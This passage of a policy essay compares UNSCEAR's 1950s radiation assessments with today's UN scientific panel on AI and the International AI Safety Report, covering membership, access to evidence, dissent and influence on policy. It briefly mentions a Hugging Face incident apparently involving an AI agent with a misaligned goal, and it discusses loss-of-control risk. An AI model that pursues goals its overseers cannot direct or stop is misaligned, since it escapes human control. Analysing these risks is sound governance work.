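The members were more careful about uncertainty in this brief than in July. They separated what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents. They did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control. The brief came out in an unedited version while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

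At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres went further than the panel and urged governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The summit's declaration was mainly a call for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

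The next day he told the Security Council that the panel "gives all countries the same evidence to work from". In the same speech, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying their risks. The panel had left such policy conclusions to others. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue these proposals.

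The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. It will draw on the panel's next annual report, and the co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The General Assembly can then decide, in the session that opens in September 2027, whether the panel and the dialogue should continue under their present terms.

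## Which parts of the UNSCEAR experience carry over to AI?

People who propose an international scientific body for AI usually take the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as their model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a "Commission on Frontier AI" modelled on the IPCC, its counterpart for biodiversity or the panel that studies the ozone layer. A few months later Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, argued for an IPCC-like body in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). Pouget, Dennis and colleagues also called for a UN process like the IPCC's in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (2024).

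*Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* (Hughes, 2025) describes the IPCC as an important model for new assessment bodies in other fields too, from biodiversity to chemical pollution. Even people who look to nuclear history for ideas about AI tend to choose institutions other than UNSCEAR. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of their work, finds frequent proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

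### How governments approve the IPCC's summaries

IPCC scientists write long technical chapters and then draft a short Summary for Policymakers. Delegates from up to 195 governments go through the summary line by line until none objects to the wording. Scientists who wrote the chapters attend to keep the delegates from approving anything that contradicts the evidence. The IPCC expresses uncertainty in words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent.

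*Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) credits this process with winning governments' support for the findings, but says it is slow, brings political negotiation into a scientific text, and lets governments influence what the summary stresses or softens. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants at a workshop that year saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI but had similar doubts. They thought the IPCC had historically understated the pace of climate change, compared with the upper range of its models. They expected an AI body to face similar pressure, because developers have commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems.

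### Who uses UNSCEAR as a model?

The advisory body that recommended the UN's AI panel named UNSCEAR as a precedent, alongside the IPCC and others. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (United Nations, 2024), adds that none of these bodies is perfectly suited to AI and that governments should not copy any of them directly.

Velasco and colleagues give UNSCEAR a larger role, calling it a "foundational template" for later bodies. They say it has lasted because the General Assembly created it, it has stable UN funding, and its assessments are kept separate from regulation, which they think shields experts from political pressure. They also say it can be slow to respond to new problems and that countries of the Global North dominated it in its early years.

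The events of 1958 only partly support their view of the separation. UNSCEAR's members had no regulatory power, yet most of their votes on the Soviet proposal followed Cold War alliances. The narrow mandate still allowed American and Soviet delegates to adopt the same report.

Neither the advisory body nor Velasco and colleagues discuss how UNSCEAR obtained its data or agreed on its wording, so the comparison below draws on the records of UNSCEAR and the two AI assessments.

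| Design choice | UNSCEAR, 1955–58 | UN AI panel | *International AI Safety Report* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | One scientist for each of 15 governments | 40 experts in a personal capacity | More than 30 writers under one Chair |
| Rival powers | American and Soviet delegates | American, Chinese and Russian experts, but no delegates | Governments nominate advisers; the United States is not among them |
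| Policy advice | Not in the mandate | Barred by the mandate | Left to policymakers |
| Evidence | Mainly American and British fallout data | Published research; developers hold much of the rest | Published research; developers hold much of the rest |
| Dissent | Votes and rejected texts in footnotes | None recorded | None recorded |

### Government delegates or independent experts

UNSCEAR's report carried political weight partly because governments had appointed the people who adopted it. A government could hardly dismiss conclusions that its own delegate had accepted, as Australia reminded France in 1973. But delegates tended to vote in their governments' interests when deciding what the evidence meant for weapons tests.

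The AI panel's strengths and weaknesses are the opposite of UNSCEAR's. Governments cannot block its text, but they don't have to stand by it either. The two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, speak only for themselves, and the US government voted against appointing the panel. Still, the panel is not completely independent of governments. Tucker and colleagues point out that member states appointed its members and that it has to publish in time for a diplomatic meeting whose date it does not control.

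Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a compromise before governments had agreed on the panel's rules. Independent experts would write the annual report, and a council of 40 elected states would approve it. The council could change the wording by a two-thirds majority, and any state could add a footnote of dissent. A single government could therefore record an objection but, unlike at the IPCC, could not delay approval of a sentence. The General Assembly did not create such a council.

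UNSCEAR's early membership suggests a weakness in this plan. A two-thirds rule protects the experts only from blocs with less than two-thirds of the seats. The United States and its treaty allies held ten of UNSCEAR's fifteen seats, exactly two-thirds, so under this rule they could have rewritten any sentence they all wanted to change. Today the bloc of developing countries for which Oweke negotiated has 134 of the UN's 193 members. On a 40-seat council with the same balance, it would have about 28 seats, one more than the 27 it would need. Blocs of this size seldom agree on everything, though, and America's allies did not always vote together in 1958.

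### Rival powers inside and outside

The United States and the Soviet Union both sat on UNSCEAR, so each had a reason to cite its findings. Mainland China, which had more than a fifth of the world's people, was not a member, and the committee had no measurements from there.

In AI, the US government has kept its distance from both assessments. They lose less information as a result than UNSCEAR lost from China's exclusion, because American companies hold most of the relevant data and several of them commented on the *International AI Safety Report*. But the assessments do lose influence, since no other government is as well placed to make those companies disclose more.

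Chinese commentators have been more willing to treat the UN panel as partly their own. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) highlighted the two Chinese members, one of whom founded Alibaba's cloud computing business. It also noted that the panel recognized AI models that Chinese developers let anyone download. The Soviet delegate used UNSCEAR similarly in December 1958, quoting the findings that suited his government. A country with its own scientists on a body has a reason to cite the results, though it often does so selectively.

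### Keeping policy out

UNSCEAR's members wrote in 1958 that ending contamination from nuclear explosions would benefit health, although the General Assembly had not asked them for advice on weapons tests. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is under a stricter rule, since its work must be "non-prescriptive", but it has also come close to giving advice. In its September brief on the break-in at Hugging Face, the panel suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, a term that at the UN usually refers to states acting together against threats to peace. A government that wanted an international agreement on AI could quote the remark, just as opponents of testing quoted UNSCEAR.

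Barring a panel from giving advice cannot make its assessment neutral, because its experts still have to choose their categories. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the UN panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. He argues that this attempt at neutrality is itself political and could lead to policies that overlook developers' responsibility.

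UNSCEAR raised a similar problem by treating all radiation together, because this suited the governments that were testing nuclear weapons. Salvaggio's criticism of the definition is reasonable, but he may overestimate the definition's effect. He himself quotes the panel's statement that the main causes of harm are "design and deployment decisions". In 1958, newspapers and diplomats quoted UNSCEAR's conclusion about nuclear explosions far more than the categories behind it.

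### Evidence from the organisations under assessment

UNSCEAR depended on the testing states for most of its fallout data, and AI assessors depend on developers for much of what they know about new systems. Other countries could check the 1950s data by collecting fallout in a pot and having a competent chemist analyze it.

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The nearest equivalent to the collecting pot is a model that anyone can download, because outsiders with enough computing power can test it without the developer's permission. They cannot do this with a model that a company keeps on its own computers, especially before release.

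Pouget and colleagues also note that assessors who use only peer-reviewed research miss the companies' newest information, which is proprietary. UNSCEAR accepted papers directly from governments without waiting for a journal to publish them. An AI body could invite submissions from companies, publish them under the companies' names and assess them openly. Morse and colleagues proposed a less formal route, an industry council that would meet the experts at least three times a year. They thought that people in industry had "unparalleled information" and would share it more readily in regular meetings. Under either arrangement, the companies would still decide what to hand over, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did.

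The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes an option in which states collect data on AI risks for the United Nations to collate. UNSCEAR worked this way. Its experience suggests that countries with well-funded programmes would supply most of the data, and that the gaps would be largest in countries that could not afford to collect any. The method would work better for reports of accidents and misuse, which can happen anywhere, than for tests of unreleased models.

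### Published disagreement

UNSCEAR's footnotes on the rejected Soviet and Indian proposals showed where the members had disagreed and how many had been on each side.

Neither AI assessment has an equivalent. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the forerunner of today's *International AI Safety Report*, often took no confident view because scientists had not yet reached a consensus. That was honest, but readers could not tell whether most experts leaned one way. Morse and colleagues wanted the experts to include every credible position, which would help show the range of views but not how many people held each.

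The UN's AI panel could adopt UNSCEAR's practice fairly easily, because its 40 members are few enough to poll. Members might then campaign for votes, and a count of 40 people chosen partly for geographical balance would not measure opinion across the field. But a government would learn much more from a sentence such as "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" if it came with the number of members who thought the chance was above 10 per cent.

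### Numbers for each side

In 1958 the Soviet Union drew a large number of victims from UNSCEAR's report, while Western governments drew a small share of natural radiation. The AI panel's July report also gave different readers different things to quote:

- The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story, put the doubling of AI task complexity every four to seven months directly under the headline.
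- The Next Web (2026) reported the warning that poorer nations might be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depended on.
- Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) began with the "shared evidence base" that the panel was offering to governments.

The estimated doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete leaves room for very different forecasts. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour. If that length doubles every seven months, the system will manage tasks of about 11 hours after two years, but if it doubles every four months, it will manage tasks of 64 hours. Even an exact rate would measure what AI can do, not how many people it will harm. Readers in 1958 could compare the dose from fallout with the dose from natural radiation, but AI risk has no such natural baseline.

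### Where the analogy is weak

**Measurement.** Each step in the 1958 fallout calculations had a unit, so a critic could change one uncertain assumption and work out a new total. According to The Global Observatory, there is no agreed way to measure AI risk, although researchers have catalogued about 1,600 separate risks.

The problem is worst for loss of control, which the panel defines as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that could lead to this: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. All three were present in the Hugging Face incident, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often they will combine or how much damage will follow. UNSCEAR's methods are therefore of little use for estimating this risk. They are more useful for harms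 that people can count, such as fraud or sexualised images of children, where countries mainly need to agree on what to count and how to count it.

UNSCEAR adopted its report 27 months after its first session. At the rates the panel cites, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would grow 14-fold to 108-fold in that time. Strontium-90 behaves the same way today as it did in 1958, so later scientists could correct the early estimates and build on them. But an accurate study of an AI model may be of little use once companies have replaced the model.

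The panel's yearly reports and short briefs reduce this problem, and Velasco and colleagues consider them a sensible departure from traditional assessments, which take five to seven years. Some findings also last longer than others, because companies' incentives and the lack of outside scrutiny change more slowly than test scores. The difference in speed between the two fields is a good reason not to copy UNSCEAR's timetable, but it has little bearing on who should sit on a panel or how members should record disagreement.

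In 1963 three governments could stop most atmospheric tests by giving orders to their own agencies. Private companies develop most advanced AI, so governments have to pass laws or negotiate with them. But companies in the United States and China produce almost all the leading general-purpose models, so two governments have direct authority over most of the developers. This makes AI somewhat more like nuclear testing than you would expect from the number of companies. It also makes the US government's absence from both assessments more serious.

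Most new fallout stopped once the three governments ended their atmospheric tests, although France and China continued theirs for years. No single decision would remove most of the risk from AI. Halting the training of more powerful models might reduce the danger of losing control, but it would not affect fraud committed with existing models or dependence on existing chatbots. Nor could anyone recall copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

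AI also has benefits that fallout did not. The panel gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and has over 3 million users in research. UNSCEAR could write that any reduction in fallout would be good for health, but no panel could make a similar claim about AI because of these benefits.

For most uses of AI, UNSCEAR's advice to weigh the hazard against the benefit, which it gave for medical X-rays, is a better guide than its approach to fallout. The fallout comparison fits AI risks that fall on people who gain nothing from the system and never agreed to use it. A serious loss of control could be one such risk.

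### Do shared numbers help when people dispute their meaning?

There is good evidence that UNSCEAR's estimates helped the fallout debate in the 1950s. American and Soviet delegates drew opposite conclusions from them without disputing the measurements, and by 1961 the American argument over fallout was mainly about whether the harm was acceptable.

But agreement on the numbers did not lead to agreement on testing, and the treaty came five years later, mainly for other reasons. Experts can also share a mistake, as they did about how long debris stayed in the stratosphere. And governments can reject a whole assessment if they dislike its conclusions. Velasco and colleagues describe an international study of agriculture from 2005 to 2008, involving more than 400 experts, that criticised industrial farming and favoured ecological methods. The United States, Canada and Australia, all large food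 exporters, rejected the final assessment.

The lesson applies to AI in a limited form. When governments accept the same numbers, they can move from arguing about facts to bargaining over the values on which they actually disagree. AI assessors can hope for this on computing power, jobs or recorded incidents, but not yet on the probability of catastrophe.

### Can a body that gives no advice change policy?

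UNSCEAR had some influence of this kind, since its 1958 report added to the pressure on American officials. But the committee was probably not decisive then, and it left almost no trace in the negotiations for the 1963 treaty.

The IPCC is a stronger example. It does not tell governments what to do, but Velasco and colleagues credit it with providing the scientific foundation for the Paris Agreement of 2015. Climate negotiators meet every year and need scientific findings, whereas UNSCEAR's reports went to a General Assembly that handled radiation science separately from disarmament. The agricultural study took sides more openly and lost the support of three important governments, which suggests that restraint has some value.

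However, restraint does not guarantee acceptance. The United States voted against the AI panel before the panel had written anything. A body that cannot give advice seems to change policy mainly when others are already pressing for change and have a forum where they can use its findings. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could become such a forum for AI, but it does not yet negotiate binding rules.

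### Does assessment delay action?

In November 1957, the General Assembly put off a decision on an international radiation conference because UNSCEAR had not finished its work. All three nuclear powers tested weapons before the report came out the following August. A government that does not want to act can cite an unfinished study as a reason to wait.

UNSCEAR probably did not delay a test ban. The United States had rejected a separate halt to hydrogen bomb tests before the committee existed, and in 1958 the committee's upcoming report made a decision more urgent.

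The history of climate policy is just as mixed. According to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, the IPCC took seven years from its creation in 1988 to report a "discernible human influence" on the climate. Governments adopted the UN climate convention before that finding, in 1992, but it set no binding limits on emissions.

It is too early to tell whether governments will use the AI panel as a reason to wait. Its members have warned that clear evidence may come too late to act on. The Fudan commentary accepted that warning but also advised against "acting hastily in the absence of common evidence", which a reluctant government could quote to justify delay. UNSCEAR's first report had a deadline, after which nobody could say that the study was unfinished. The AI panel will publish every year, so governments could always wait for the next report unless they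 decide in advance which findings would lead them to act.
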